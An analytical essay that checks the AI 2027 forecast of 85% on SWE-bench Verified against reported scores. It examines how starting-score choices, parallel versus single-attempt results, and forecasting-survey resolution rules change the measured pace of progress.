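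Both scores above 85% come from Anthropic's own tests. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark itself, lists no model higher than Opus 4.7, at 83%. Epoch's scores also depend on how it runs the benchmark, since models did significantly better after it upgraded its scaffold and raised its token limits in February 2026. The developers' scores seem the fairer test of this forecast, because the forecasters used Anthropic's score for Opus 4.1 when they graded the forecast.

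The 2026 scores may also partly reflect memorization rather than skill. Anthropic screened the benchmark and found some issues that Opus 4.7 might have memorized. It reports that Opus 4.7's lead over Opus 4.6 holds when it excludes those issues. This is evidence that the newer model is better, but it doesn't show whether that model would still score above 85% without them.

No published parallel score has passed 85%. The highest is Sonnet 4.5's 82.0%, from September 2025. Anthropic seems to have stopped publishing parallel scores for SWE-bench Verified after that, and it had already left one out for Opus 4.1. *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* mentions parallel attempts only on a test the company gives job applicants, and the Opus 4.7 announcement has no parallel score for SWE-bench Verified. Neither announcement gives a reason.

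With Opus 4.5, parallel attempts would probably have reached about 85% in November 2025, less than three months after the deadline. In Anthropic's published results, parallel attempts turned between 18% and 27% of a model's failures into successes. For Sonnet 4, for example, they added 7.5 points out of a possible 27.3. Opus 4.5 failed 19.1% of the issues in single attempts, so recovering a similar share would have given it a parallel score between 84.4% and 86.2%. Kim and colleagues' tournament used a different scaffold and recovered 23% of Opus 4.5's failures, which is within the same range. Anthropic never published a parallel score for Opus 4.5, so this estimate could easily be off by a point or two.

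### How much depends on the starting score?

Because *AI 2027* gave no starting score, anyone who wants to know how much of the forecast progress had happened by August has to supply one. The calculation is

share of forecast gain = (score at the deadline − starting score) / (85 − starting score).

The table shows the result for four starting scores. The last column gives the month when scores would have reached 85% if they had kept rising at the same rate.

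| Starting score | Best score by 31 August 2025 | Share of forecast gain | 85% at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72% (the AI Futures Project's figure) | 74.5% | 2.5 of 13.0 points, or 19% | May 2027 |
| 65.4% (top of the public leaderboard) | 74.5% | 9.1 of 19.6 points, or 46% | February 2026 |
| 62.3% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, single attempt) | 74.5% | 12.2 of 22.7 points, or 54% | January 2026 |
| 70.3% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, parallel) | 80.2% | 9.9 of 14.7 points, or 67% | November 2025 |

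The three rows for 74.5% describe the same August result, but progress looks more than twice as fast in one as in another because they use different starting scores. Raising the starting score from 65.4% to 72% subtracts 6.6 points from both the actual and forecast gains, which removes most of the actual gain of 9.1 points but only a third of the forecast gain of 19.6. Using GPT-5's 74.9% instead of 74.5% would raise each of the three shares by only two or three percentage points.

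The strongest reason to use 72% is that the AI Futures Project used it. If the authors believed in April that the best score was 72%, they were predicting a rise of 13 points. But in its grading post, the project doesn't explain where the figure came from. It is close to the 71.7% that OpenAI had announced for o3, a score whose status is disputed. No entry on the public leaderboard was that high when *AI 2027* came out.

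The leaderboard figure of 65.4% has the advantage of having been public at the time. A commenter on *Checking in on AI-2027*, the October 2025 post, used it to argue that the AI 2027 forecast was not based on parallel scores. However, a leaderboard score isn't necessarily a single-attempt score. Trae, a coding tool, later took a leading place with a score of about 71% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet by generating several candidate patches and choosing among them. The model's single-attempt score was almost nine points lower.

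The closest comparison is between Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 62.3% and Opus 4.1's 74.5%. Both are single-attempt scores that Anthropic obtained with its own simple scaffolds, although it removed one tool between the two tests. By this comparison, just over half of the forecast gain had happened by the deadline.

The forecast may also have started from the wrong score. Suppose it assumed a rise of 13 points from 72%, when the true starting score was 65.4%. The actual rise of 9.1 points was then 70% of the expected rise. Of the 10.5 points by which the forecast missed, 6.6 would come from the wrong starting score and only 3.9 from slower progress. Someone using the forecast to judge how fast AI is advancing should care mostly about the 3.9. We don't know whether this happened, but the possibility is a good reason for forecasters to write down the current score they are assuming as well as the score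 they predict.

### Calculating the pace from elapsed time

The pace of progress compares the share of the forecast gain with the share of the forecast time:

pace = share of forecast gain / share of forecast time.

*AI 2027* came out on 3 April 2025, 150 days before the 31 August deadline. At the deadline all of the forecast time had passed, so the pace equaled the share of the gain, which ranged from 0.19 to 0.67 depending on the row of the table. However, these figures are for a single day, and scores jump when companies release models. When Anthropic released Opus 4.1 on 5 August, it said it planned substantially larger improvements in the coming weeks. Sonnet 4.5 arrived 29 days after the deadline and raised the share of the gain, measured from a starting score of 72%, from 19% to 40%.

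The choice of starting score mattered less over time. By 31 December, 272 days after publication, Opus 4.5 had raised the best single-attempt score to 80.9%. Starting from 72%, this was 68% of the forecast gain in 181% of the forecast time, or 0.38 times the forecast pace. Starting from 65.4%, it was 0.44 times the forecast pace. Four months earlier, the figures had been 0.19 starting from 72% and 0.46 starting from 65.4%.

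Once a score passes 85%, we can ignore the starting score and divide the forecast time by the actual time. The forecast time was 150 days, taking "mid-2025" to mean the end of August. Mythos Preview came 369 days after publication, so the pace was 150/369, or 0.41. With Opus 4.7, it was 0.40. If "mid-2025" meant 1 July, the forecast time would be only 89 days and the pace would be 0.24.

A pace of 0.41 may be slightly too low, because Mythos Preview overshot 85% by nearly nine points. A straight line from Opus 4.6 in February to Mythos Preview in April crosses 85% in late February, which would make the pace 0.46. But no model scoring 85% was available in February, and the forecast was for agents' actual scores, not interpolated ones. A reasonable range for single attempts is 0.4 to 0.46.

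These dates also let us check the speeds measured in August. At the speed measured from 72%, scores would have reached 85% in May 2027, more than a year after they did. At the speed measured from 65.4%, they would have reached it in February 2026, about six weeks before they did. This suggests that 19% was a bad estimate of how fast scores were rising, and anyone who had used it to stretch the rest of the *AI 2027* timeline would have stretched it far too much. The dates don't show which starting score *AI 2027* assumed in April 2025.

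No published score with parallel attempts passed 85%. If Opus 4.5 would have reached 85% this way in late November, about 235 days after the forecast was published, the pace was roughly 0.64. This is close to the 0.67 in the August table, but it depends on the estimate of Opus 4.5's unpublished score.

### Why mixing the two kinds of score misleads

Between February and August 2025, Anthropic's best single-attempt score rose by 12.2 points, from 62.3% to 74.5%. Its best parallel score rose by 9.9 points, from 70.3% to 80.2%. Both are reasonable measures of progress over that period, and they give similar results.

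Comparing a single-attempt score with a parallel score can give very different answers depending on which comes first. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet's parallel score to Opus 4.1's single-attempt score, the rise is only 4.2 points, or 29% of the gain needed to reach 85%. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet's single-attempt score to Sonnet 4's parallel score, the rise is 17.9 points, or 79% of the gain needed. The first comparison hides most of the progress because only the older model's score benefits from extra attempts. The second counts that benefit as progress, although a company could have had it in February by running Claude 3.7 Sonnet more times.

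Anthropic's *The best AI for developers* displayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 70.3% in large type without mentioning that it came from parallel attempts. A reader who remembered that number and later saw Sonnet 4's 72.7% would have thought the new model was 2.4 points better, when the like-for-like difference was 10.4 points.

The AI Futures Project may also have compared a parallel score with a single-attempt score. Opus 4.1's score came from a single attempt, but the project's 72% starting score may be o3's, which OpenAI may have got from several attempts. If so, the 19% understates progress for the same reason as the 29% above.

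Using one kind of score throughout solves this problem, but the forecast never specified which kind its 85% referred to. The forecast is more ambitious if it referred to single attempts, since it then required a rise of 22.7 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet rather than 14.7.

### The published verdicts

The July 2025 post was the earliest of the four main verdicts. Its author took about 65% as the starting score, from Augment Agent v0, and about 75% as the best score in mid-July. Scores had therefore risen ten points and had ten to go, so the author estimated that the full rise would take six months instead of three. With the end of August as the deadline, only about two thirds of the time had passed by mid-July, and the pace was closer to 0.7 of the forecast. But the best scores then barely changed for six weeks, so "about half speed" had become accurate by the deadline, and it is not far from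 the eventual 0.41.

One commenter on that post doubted that any agent would reach 85% in single attempts by the end of August. Opus 4 had not beaten the smaller Sonnet 4, and OpenAI's Codex had barely beaten o3, and the commenter took this as a sign that the remaining issues were quite hard. The commenter also noted that 85% was either about 15 or about 23 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, depending on which of its scores one used, and wished the authors had said which score they considered the best at the time.

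The October post judged the forecast much more favorably. It counted Sonnet 4.5's parallel score of 82% and concluded that this was three points short and one month late, so *AI 2027* was behind by "weeks, not months". The post also said that Opus 4.1 had already scored 80% in August, but Anthropic reported 74.5% for that model and no parallel score. The 80% presumably belongs to Sonnet 4, which had reached 80.2% in May.

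That error makes the summer look like a period of steady progress towards 85%, when the best published parallel score only went from 80.2% in May to 82.0% at the end of September. The author also treated 82% as if it were the forecast 85%, estimating in the comments that progress was about 25% slower than forecast because the benchmark results had come after five months instead of four. The last three points were slow to arrive. Later in the discussion, the author agreed that scores on this benchmark were behind the forecast, but still didn't consider a slowdown of 25% to 33% significant.

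A commenter who disagreed with the post offered two calculations, both using only parallel scores. In the first, the forecast required a rise of about 15 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 70.3% in five months, or 3 points a month. The actual rise was about 12 points in six months, or 2 a month, which is 33% slower. This calculation is sound but limited, and it puts progress at about 0.67 times the forecast pace.

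The commenter's second calculation used only the most recent months. Scores had risen by 1.8 points in the four months since Sonnet 4, and at that rate the remaining three points would take nearly seven more months. The forecast would then come true in late April 2026, after more than twelve months instead of five, making progress over 60% slower than forecast. Single-attempt scores did pass 85% close to that date. The match is partly luck, because the commenter was extrapolating parallel scores, which probably passed 85% sooner. A rate based on two models also depends heavily on which two are used.

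Another participant counted four months from the forecast's publication to August and put the delay at 20% to 25% by late September. They expected scores to reach the forecast level in October or November, which would have meant taking 40% to 50% longer than forecast. The forecast may have been about right for scores that used parallel attempts.

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project called progress on SWE-bench Verified "surprisingly slow", comparing the forecast of 85% with Opus 4.1's 74.5%, from a starting point of 72%. In its post, the project doesn't give a pace for this forecast or the formula it used, but refers readers to a spreadsheet of individual predictions and outcomes. Dividing the actual gain of 2.5 points by the forecast gain of 13 points would give 19%, far below the project's overall figure of 65% for its quantitative forecasts.

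To their credit, the authors did not pick a starting score that flattered them, because theirs gives the worst result of the four in the table. But by the time they published the grades, Opus 4.5 had reached 80.9%, and the same starting score gave a pace of 0.38 at the end of December. The August result shows whether the forecast came true on time, but the December figure was better for adjusting later dates because it used four more months of evidence.

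### The survey's miss

Respondents to the AI 2025 survey also overestimated scores on this benchmark. Their median forecast was 88% by 31 December 2025, and the organisers settled the question at 80.9%, the score that ITPro's *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner* reports for Opus 4.5. The forecast missed by seven points, compared with ten for *AI 2027* at its own deadline.

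Here too, the share of the forecast gain that scores achieved depends on the starting score. It was 78% measured from the survey's original 55%, which came from Amazon's Q Developer Agent, but only 56% measured from o3's 71.7%. Epoch AI found that some of the lower forecasts came from people who had reasoned from the 55%, apparently because the organisers didn't update the survey's reference figures until several weeks after it opened. If everyone had started from 71.7%, the median forecast would probably have been higher and overshot by more.

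Some respondents who explained their high forecasts thought that coding problems particularly suited reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Others expected companies to train hard for this benchmark because Anthropic often put it first in its announcements. A few argued that once scores start climbing steeply, they usually keep climbing until they are near the maximum, which these respondents put at about 90%.

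Epoch's author thinks all of these arguments are broadly right and finds the miss slightly puzzling. Faulty problems may have stopped scores from rising much above 80%, although Epoch AI had estimated that only 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed, which would leave room for scores of 90% or more. The author adds that 87% of the problems were solved by at least one of the many models Epoch ran on the benchmark. The two remaining suggestions are that models still failed on some solvable problems or that the miss was chance. The author concludes that forecasters as a group shouldn't change their views much because of it.

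The 87% makes the miss less puzzling than Epoch's author suggests. It counts a problem as solved if any model Epoch tested ever solved it, so it is like a pass@k score with different models in place of repeated attempts. The median respondent therefore predicted that a single agent, with one attempt at each problem, would do slightly better than all those models combined. The comparison is only approximate, because developers often get higher scores than Epoch does. Even so, 88% was a demanding forecast, and missing it by seven points doesn't need a special explanation.

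The survey's forecast came true with a shorter delay than that of *AI 2027*, even though its target was higher. Mythos Preview passed both the survey's 88% and the scenario's 85% on 7 April 2026, 97 days after the survey's deadline and 219 days after the scenario's. Opus 4.7's 87.6% would have fallen two issues short of the survey's target. Respondents had allowed 396 days from the day the survey opened, and the score took 493, for a pace of 0.80. That is nearly twice the pace for *AI 2027* because the survey's respondents had allowed thirteen months for the rise, while *AI 2027* had allowed five.

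## What did the rules of the forecasting questions allow?

*AI 2027* set no rules about which scores would count towards its 85%. The AI 2025 survey's rules allowed a system to make several attempts at a problem, as long as the hidden tests weren't used to choose among them and the whole run cost no more than paying a human.

The survey's organisers applied these rules unevenly. They settled the OSWorld question with a score that apparently used ten parallel attempts per task, but they settled SWE-bench Verified at 80.9% even though Anthropic had reported 82.0% with parallel attempts. They also excluded o3's 71.7% on the grounds that it was the best of five attempts, although OpenAI's documents suggest it was a single-attempt score.

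### The rule, clause by clause

Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, opened markets to match the survey's questions and wrote the rules out in full. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified by December 31st 2025?* covers any "AI system", so a clever scaffold counts as well as a better model. The system has to work under realistic conditions of use. Tools, scaffolds and other ways of getting more out of a finished model are all acceptable on two conditions:

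1. The system has no systematic unfair advantage over the humans it is compared with. The examples are having several outputs graded automatically when the humans can't, and using the internet when the humans can't.
2. The system uses no more compute than one could buy with the wages of a human who does the same task equally well.

The ban on pass@k follows from the first condition. An engineer who fixes a GitHub issue doesn't have the hidden tests, so a system that uses them to pick its best patch has an unfair advantage. A final clause lets the organisers adjust or disqualify a score if there is evidence that training on the benchmark substantially raised it.

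These conditions don't exclude a score just because it is best-of-n. A selector without access to the hidden tests uses no information that an engineer lacks, and an engineer can also write three fixes and keep the one that looks best. Anthropic's method for Claude 4 used the visible tests and a scoring model, so it would be acceptable if it was cheap enough.

The organisers' own summary of the rule is stricter. In their May 2025 update, Binksmith and colleagues wrote that they accept only PASS@1, which they explained as "best of 1 attempt". They again gave the reason that engineers don't have the hidden tests. This justifies refusing the best of five graded attempts, but not a result chosen from five attempts without using the tests.

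The Manifold text adds that, luckily, the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard accepts only PASS@1 submissions. Each entry does submit only one patch per issue, but the SWE-bench maintainers also admit systems that make several attempts and then choose one. Relying on the leaderboard to enforce a one-attempt rule therefore meant accepting best-of-n scores. For example, Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for machine-learning developers, topped the leaderboard with an agent built on OpenAI's o1. The agent made five parallel attempts at each issue and chose one in a "crosscheck" step, with o1 as the tie-breaker.

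The wage condition is harder to check. Suppose an engineer earns $60 an hour and needs 15 minutes to resolve an issue. The limit is then $15, which covers 30 attempts at 50 cents each. Outsiders can't do this calculation for Anthropic's parallel scores, because the company published neither the cost nor the number of attempts.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, uses much the same standard for her own 2026 predictions. Where the budget is unclear, she writes in a post for Planned Obsolescence, she imagines the AI spending about what a human would cost. She thinks the exact amount usually doesn't matter, because an AI will tend to either fail at any realistic budget or succeed very cheaply. That may be right for a task like organising a party, but it is less helpful for benchmark scores, where a few points can decide the result and extra attempts can add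 those points.

### Why the best of 128 attempts counted on RE-Bench

RE-Bench is METR's set of seven open-ended machine-learning problems, such as making a program run faster. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting code, and a score of 1 means the result matches a strong reference solution. Because the score depends on things like running time, the human experts METR tested could measure their own progress as they worked. Keeping the best of many scored attempts therefore gives an AI no information that the humans lacked, so the rules of Manifold's matching market for RE-Bench allow this method, called pass@k.

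The best result when the survey opened was 0.61, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model made 128 30-minute attempts at each task, and the scoring program picked the best. Binksmith and colleagues put the cost at about $1,300, compared with $1,500 for a median human expert, who scored 0.66 in eight hours. They accepted the result because it cost less than the human.

The margin is small and depends on which human one hires. Experts at the 90th percentile scored 1.22 in eight hours, so one of them could presumably have reached 0.61 for less than $1,300. The organisers acknowledged that better-qualified people might lower the human cost. In their figures, an older version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.39 in a run that cost $1,500. That run would presumably have failed the wage condition, since a median expert scored much higher for the same money.

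The organisers also applied the condition to FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's o3 had reportedly scored 24%, but they marked this as unconfirmed because they didn't know what the run had cost. They called it their best guess, interpolated from cost estimates for o3 and for humans.

The organisers accepted scores from incomplete tests. The RE-Bench question covered the original seven tasks, but according to Epoch AI, the final score of 1.13 came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of them. Cybench is a set of 40 cybersecurity exercises, but Cotra notes that Anthropic had reimplemented only 39. Opus 4.5 solved 32 of those, and the organisers accepted the resulting score of 82%.

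### The ten attempts behind the OSWorld score

OSWorld's human comparison group was computer science students, who completed 72.4% of the tasks. The rules of Manifold's *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* exclude pass@k scores because the students apparently got one attempt each and couldn't see the scoring function. According to the rules, the students would probably have done better with several attempts.

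Epoch AI first reported the OSWorld result as 66.3% and later changed it to 72.6%. It doesn't name the system behind the new figure, but Simular, a company that builds computer-using agents, announced on 16 December that its Agent S had also scored 72.6%, just above the human baseline (Simular, 2025).

Simular's *gui-agents*, a page for developers, shows how much of this came from parallel attempts. The latest version, Agent S3, scored 66% on its own and 72.6% with a method called Behavior Best-of-N. In this method, the agent attempts the task several times, a model summarizes what the agent did in each attempt, and a judge compares the summaries to choose one attempt. *Behavior Best-of-N achieves near human performance* describes an earlier run that scored 70% on 2 October 2025, using GPT-5 and ten attempts per task. The December score presumably also used ten attempts per task.

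A trader on the Manifold market concluded that Simular's method didn't break the ban on pass@k. Using the definition by Mark Chen and colleagues, the trader argued that pass@k requires independent, complete attempts and a way to check which are correct. According to the trader, Simular's attempts share a plan and branch off partway through the task, only one finishes, and none is checked for correctness.

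The trader's conclusion is right, but most of the argument is wrong. Behavior Best-of-N makes several separate runs and then selects one, as Simular's results for "3 rollouts" on another benchmark show. It isn't pass@k because the judge doesn't use the benchmark's scoring function. The trader compared the system to a person who considers several plans before acting, but it is more like a student who does the task on ten computers and hands in the result that looks best.

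Simular's score therefore satisfies the ban on pass@k but fits poorly with the reason for it. The organisers objected partly to extra attempts themselves, because the students got only one.

The score may also fail the wage condition. The students took about two minutes on a typical task, which would cost $1 at $30 an hour. Ten attempts of up to 100 steps each could take 1,000 calls to a model, which would have to average no more than a tenth of a cent each to stay within $1. Many attempts end sooner, but it would still be surprising if the system were cheaper than the students.

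It was also unclear which version of OSWorld to use, because its creators had moved to a revised benchmark, OSWorld-Verified, during 2025. Lifland said in the market's comments that the question should be settled on the organisers' best estimate for the original version, and that he would probably ask the creators for a score. Another trader pointed out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored 26% to 28% on the original and about 36% on the revised version, while OpenAI's computer-using agent had dropped from 36% to about 31%. The post about Simular's October run describes it as a result on OSWorld-Verified, so the final 72.6% probably comes from the revised version too.

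The market closed on 17 January 2026 with 70–80% as the winning range, based on the revised figure of 72.6%. The original figure of 66.3% would have made 60–70% the winner.

### Why 80.9% and not 82.0%?

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82.0% on SWE-bench Verified using the same kind of method as Simular, but the organisers resolved the question at 80.9%, Opus 4.5's single-attempt score. Epoch AI's review lists the 80.9% and does not discuss the 82.0%.

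The organisers may have been following their stricter summary of the rule, which allowed one attempt per issue, but then they should have left out Simular's score as well. They may have thought that Anthropic hadn't shown its method was cheap enough, which would be a sound objection, but it seems to apply to Simular too. Or they may have taken the main score of the newest leading model and overlooked a higher one in an older announcement.

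The choice of score makes little difference to the forecasters' accuracy. If the 82.0% score had counted, the median forecast of 88% would have been six points too high instead of about seven.

In the May 2025 update, Binksmith and colleagues wrote that the best score had risen from 62% to 70% since December, but they didn't name the system. The obvious candidate is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 70.3% using parallel attempts. If so, the organisers accepted a best-of-n score in the same passage in which they rejected o3's for using several attempts. But they may have meant o3 or o4-mini, the newer OpenAI models that were out by then. OpenAI averaged four tries per issue for o3 and o4-mini, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), so theirs were single-attempt scores.

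The organisers don't seem to have used the contamination clause on this benchmark, since 80.9% is exactly the score Anthropic reported. In February 2026, after the question's deadline, OpenAI published evidence that models had trained on the benchmark.

### Was o3's 71.7% the best of five attempts?

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, about three weeks after the survey opened. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details o3 reasoning model with record-breaking benchmark scores* (2024) noted that the company hadn't explained how the model worked or said when customers might get it. The organisers excluded o3's 71.7% score because, they wrote, it was "PASS@5 (best of 5 attempts)".

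OpenAI described its method in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, published in February 2025. Each model got "5 tries to generate a candidate patch", and OpenAI counted the result as incorrect if the model failed after five attempts. Whether this is pass@5 depends on what "failed" means. The score is the best of five if a try fails when its patch doesn't pass the hidden tests, but not if a try fails only when the model produces no patch to grade.

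The second reading is much more likely. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) contains the same sentence about five tries, and there OpenAI averaged the results of the non-empty patches instead of taking the best one. It counted an issue as wrong outright only if all five tries produced empty patches. The February paper shows the o1 and o3 scores in the same chart and describes a single method for both.

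The paper also states that OpenAI used no specialised test-time strategy on SWE-bench Verified. o3 did have help choosing its answers to problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces, and the paper describes the learned scoring function that ranked them. OpenAI's 2025 model card suggests why the extra tries for empty patches were needed. OpenAI's older scaffold, Agentless, produced errors often enough to affect the results, and OpenAI dropped the extra tries when it moved to a different scaffold.

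The February paper reports gains between models but doesn't list o3's score in its text. Adding the gains of 8.6 and 22.8 points to o1-preview's 41.3% gives 72.7% for o3, within a point of the announced score.

It would also have been odd for OpenAI to report pass@5 here, because OpenAI follows the same principle as the survey. It reports pass@1 on SWE-bench Verified because a working engineer doesn't know the hidden tests in advance. For coding questions from its own job interviews, it reports pass@128, because candidates are given the tests and can check their answers before submitting. On Codeforces, it allowed o3 ten submissions per problem because human contestants can resubmit too, but it admitted that the comparison wasn't exact, since contestants see only the results of preliminary tests during the contest.

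The 71.7% was therefore probably a single-attempt score, slightly inflated by how OpenAI treated empty patches. If 5% of the attempts on every issue had been empty, for example, counting them as failures would have lowered the score to 68.1%. The organisers gave the number of attempts as their reason for excluding the score, which seems to have been a misunderstanding. They could still have objected that o3 was unreleased and its cost uncertain.

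The exclusion didn't last. Epoch AI wrote its review with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, the two groups behind the survey, and the review gives 71.7% as the starting score after o3's announcement. The AI Futures Project also starts from 72% when it grades *AI 2027*. If the organisers had kept to their decision, the starting score at the end of the survey would have been about 62%. A separate Manifold market, *Top SWE-Bench Verified score in 2025?*, gives 62.2% as the best performance in December 2024. Measured from 62%, scores had made 73% of the forecast gain by the end of 2025, compared with 56% when measured from o3's score.

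If the AI Futures Project's 72% came from o3, the project compared two scores of the same kind when it set that figure against Opus 4.1's 74.5%, rather than a parallel score with a single-attempt one. The small gain between them is partly due to when companies announced their models. OpenAI published o3's score months before customers could use the model, so the best announced score jumped early and then rose by less than three points in eight months. Anthropic's released models improved by much more between February and August 2025 because they started from a lower score.

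### The betting markets

The Manifold markets that copied the survey were resolved using AI Digest's results, so they aren't independent evidence of which scores should have counted. At one point before the SWE-bench Verified market closed, traders put a 59% chance on a final score between 75% and 85%, and a 36% chance on a higher score. Both 80.9% and 82.0% fall between 75% and 85%, so the organisers' choice between them didn't affect the outcome of any bet.

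One trader argued that the result would depend mainly on how many of the benchmark's questions were faulty. The trader expected a score above 90% if about 3% were faulty, and below 90% if 7% were.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, also hosted copies of the questions. The latest estimate for *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified by December 31st 2025?* is 81.8%. For *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* (2024), the median of eleven forecasters was 72.3% by mid-June 2025. That was only 0.3 points below the final score of 72.6%, but six points above the 66.3% that Epoch AI first reported.

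Manifold's *Best Lab on SWE-Bench Verified EOY 2025* market was to resolve to the company with the highest score in an official press release, regardless of how the score was produced. It resolved to Anthropic on 31 January. Under that rule, the 82.0% would have counted without any argument about attempts, wages or hidden tests, though Anthropic would have won with either score.

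## Should a score from parallel attempts count towards a forecast?

A best-of-n score should count towards a forecast about what AI systems can do, because the system chooses one patch to submit without seeing the hidden tests, but a pass@k score should not, because identifying the correct patch among the k attempts requires those tests. For the *AI 2027* forecast, single-attempt scores are the better comparison, mainly because the forecasters used one when they graded themselves.

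Readers began arguing about this in July 2025, when a commenter on *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* suggested counting Anthropic's 80.2% score for Claude Sonnet 4. In much of the argument since then, people have treated best-of-n and pass@k as the same thing. They also wanted to use the forecast for different purposes, and the right score depends on the purpose.

### Codex-1 and Claude on the same list

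In another forum discussion that month, a participant defended *AI 2027* by listing the best scores on the benchmark: 83.86% for OpenAI's codex-1, 80.2% for Sonnet 4 and 79.4% for Opus 4. The participant labelled codex-1's score "pass@8" and the other two "pass@several", as if the scores differed only in the number of attempts.

Anthropic's scoring model chose one patch per issue, while codex-1 got credit if any of its eight patches passed the hidden tests. OpenAI excluded 23 issues that it couldn't run, so codex-1's score of 83.86% corresponds to 400 of the remaining 477. Its single-attempt score of 72.1% corresponds to about 344. To get all of the roughly 56 additional issues right, a user would have to pick out a correct patch whenever the eight included one.

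The list puts codex-1 ahead of Sonnet 4, but with a selector like Anthropic's, codex-1 would probably have been behind. If it had recovered the same share of failures as Anthropic's models, it would have scored between 77.1% and 79.6%. This is a rough estimate, since OpenAI might have built a better selector.

Counting pass@k would also make the forecast much easier to meet. When OpenAI published codex-1's scores on 16 May 2025, six weeks after *AI 2027* came out, agents would have been only 1.1 points short of the forecast 85%, with more than three months to go. Opus 4.5 would later have passed 85%, since Kim and colleagues measured its pass@16 at 85.4%.

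The confusion can also make Anthropic's scores seem ineligible. The participant believed that the rule in Manifold's *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* excluded the whole list, but argued for counting the scores anyway. The rule's ban on pass@k doesn't cover Anthropic's scores, because the selector never saw the hidden tests. Someone else in the discussion correctly distinguished the two cases, objecting to codex-1's score because the model doesn't know which of its patches is correct, but accepting Claude's as long as the attempts cost no more than an engineer.

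### Arguments for counting best-of-n

*Checking in on AI-2027* counts Sonnet 4.5's 82.0% on the grounds that benchmarks like this one measure capability, not cost. It also argues that no amount of spending could have produced such a score before 2025. That is probably true, since extra attempts help an older model only up to a point.

So the 82.0% reflects a real advance. But Sonnet 4.5's single-attempt score of 77.2%, also a record, reflects the same advance without the extra attempts. The argument shows that AI systems had improved, which nobody in the discussion denied, but not whether they had improved as much as forecast.

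Another argument relies on the wording of the forecast. The footnote in *AI 2027* predicts that coding agents will "move towards functioning like Devin", an agent that carries out programming tasks on its own, and then gives the 85%. The participant who made the July list reasoned that agents are presumably allowed to iterate while they work. They are, but an agent already iterates plenty within a single attempt. Starting eight agents on the same issue is a different procedure, and we can't tell from the word "agents" whether the forecast was meant to include it.

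The scenario's main text gives a better hint. In a passage that AI Futures Project quotes in its grading post, the authors predicted that the best performance would cost hundreds of dollars a month, so they evidently weren't forecasting only what cheap agents could do. But an engineer who earns $60 an hour costs about $9,600 for a month of full-time work, so an agent could meet the survey's condition of costing no more than a human and still be far more expensive than the agents the scenario described.

 

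The comparison with an engineer who drafts several fixes and submits one is more persuasive. An employer can even put several people on the same problem. Binksmith and colleagues report that on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning problems, the best of eight expert runs scored 1.27, compared with 0.66 for the median expert, but cost about $10,000 instead of $1,500. Since people also do better with parallel attempts, it seems fair to allow AI systems the same method if the cost is counted too.

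Supporters can also point out that companies such as Trae and Simular build products around parallel attempts. This argument holds only if customers get the system that the company tested. Anthropic kept its scoring model internal, so a customer who ran Sonnet 4 eight times on a bug would have needed another way to choose among the patches.

### Arguments against

A commenter on the October post objected that Anthropic had not disclosed its number of attempts, so nobody can check whether they cost less than a human. The commenter also noted that the company had used up to 256 attempts per question on a science benchmark.

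Anthropic's prices at least indicate how many attempts could plausibly fit within a cost limit. Anthropic charged $3 per million tokens that Sonnet 4 read and $15 per million it wrote. The $15 that an engineer might earn for a 15-minute repair would pay for Sonnet 4 to read five million tokens. If 256 attempts shared that budget, each could read fewer than 20,000 tokens, with no money left for writing. A normal attempt needs far more than that, even with a discount for repeated text, because an agent rereads its growing history at every step. Four attempts would get 1.25 million tokens each, which could well be enough.

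Anthropic's score therefore almost certainly fails the cost condition if the company made 256 attempts at each short repair, but may pass if it made four. Outsiders can't tell which it did. Codex-1's pass@8 is easier to judge because it fails the hidden-test condition regardless of what the eight attempts cost.

The same commenter worried that Anthropic's scoring model might not work beyond the repositories in the benchmark. This is plausible, since nearly half of the issues come from Django, and the model could learn what Django's maintainers tend to accept. Anthropic's assurance that it used no hidden test information doesn't rule this out, because the company hasn't described the model's training data.

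However, a selector can produce gains like Anthropic's without special tuning. Kim and colleagues' full method added about as many points with each model judging its own attempts. Tuning is also a concern for single-attempt scores, since the model itself may have learned from these public repositories.

Outsiders can't reproduce Anthropic's parallel scores without the scoring model, which matters when someone has to settle a bet. Manifold's *In what year will AI achieve a score of 95% or higher* requires confirmation from a peer-reviewed paper, an official leaderboard entry or another credible source. A strict judge might reject a company's own announcement under that rule, but would then also have to reject the single-attempt scores that companies announce, including the 74.5% for Opus 4.1 that the AI Futures Project used to grade its forecast.

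### What did the forecasters have in mind?

The October commenter inferred that *AI 2027* hadn't started its forecast from a parallel score, because the public leaderboard didn't list Claude 3.7 Sonnet's parallel score. This is weak evidence, since Anthropic had announced that score in February and the forecasters could easily have seen it.

The forecast of 85% doesn't settle the question either, because it would have been a reasonable extrapolation of single-attempt or parallel-attempt scores. The trend in single-attempt scores pointed to about 83% by the end of August 2025, and parallel attempts that recovered the usual share of failures would have raised this to between 86% and 88%.

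The AI Futures Project's grading of its own forecast is better evidence. It gave 74.5% as the best actual score, although Anthropic had announced 80.2% in May. Using the higher score would have reduced the miss from 10.5 points to 4.8, so the authors had a reason to count it if they thought it was eligible. Two of them, Lifland and Dean, had also helped run the survey that, according to its organisers, accepted only one attempt per issue.

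None of this is conclusive. The authors may have overlooked the 80.2%, and the survey's organisers later accepted an OSWorld score that apparently used ten attempts per task. Even so, single attempts are the more likely reading.

### Forecasting the limit of capability

Someone who wants to know the most that AI systems can do should count best-of-n scores and needn't worry much about their cost. Manifold's question about a score of 95% uses this approach, with the compute allowance set to "Unlimited".

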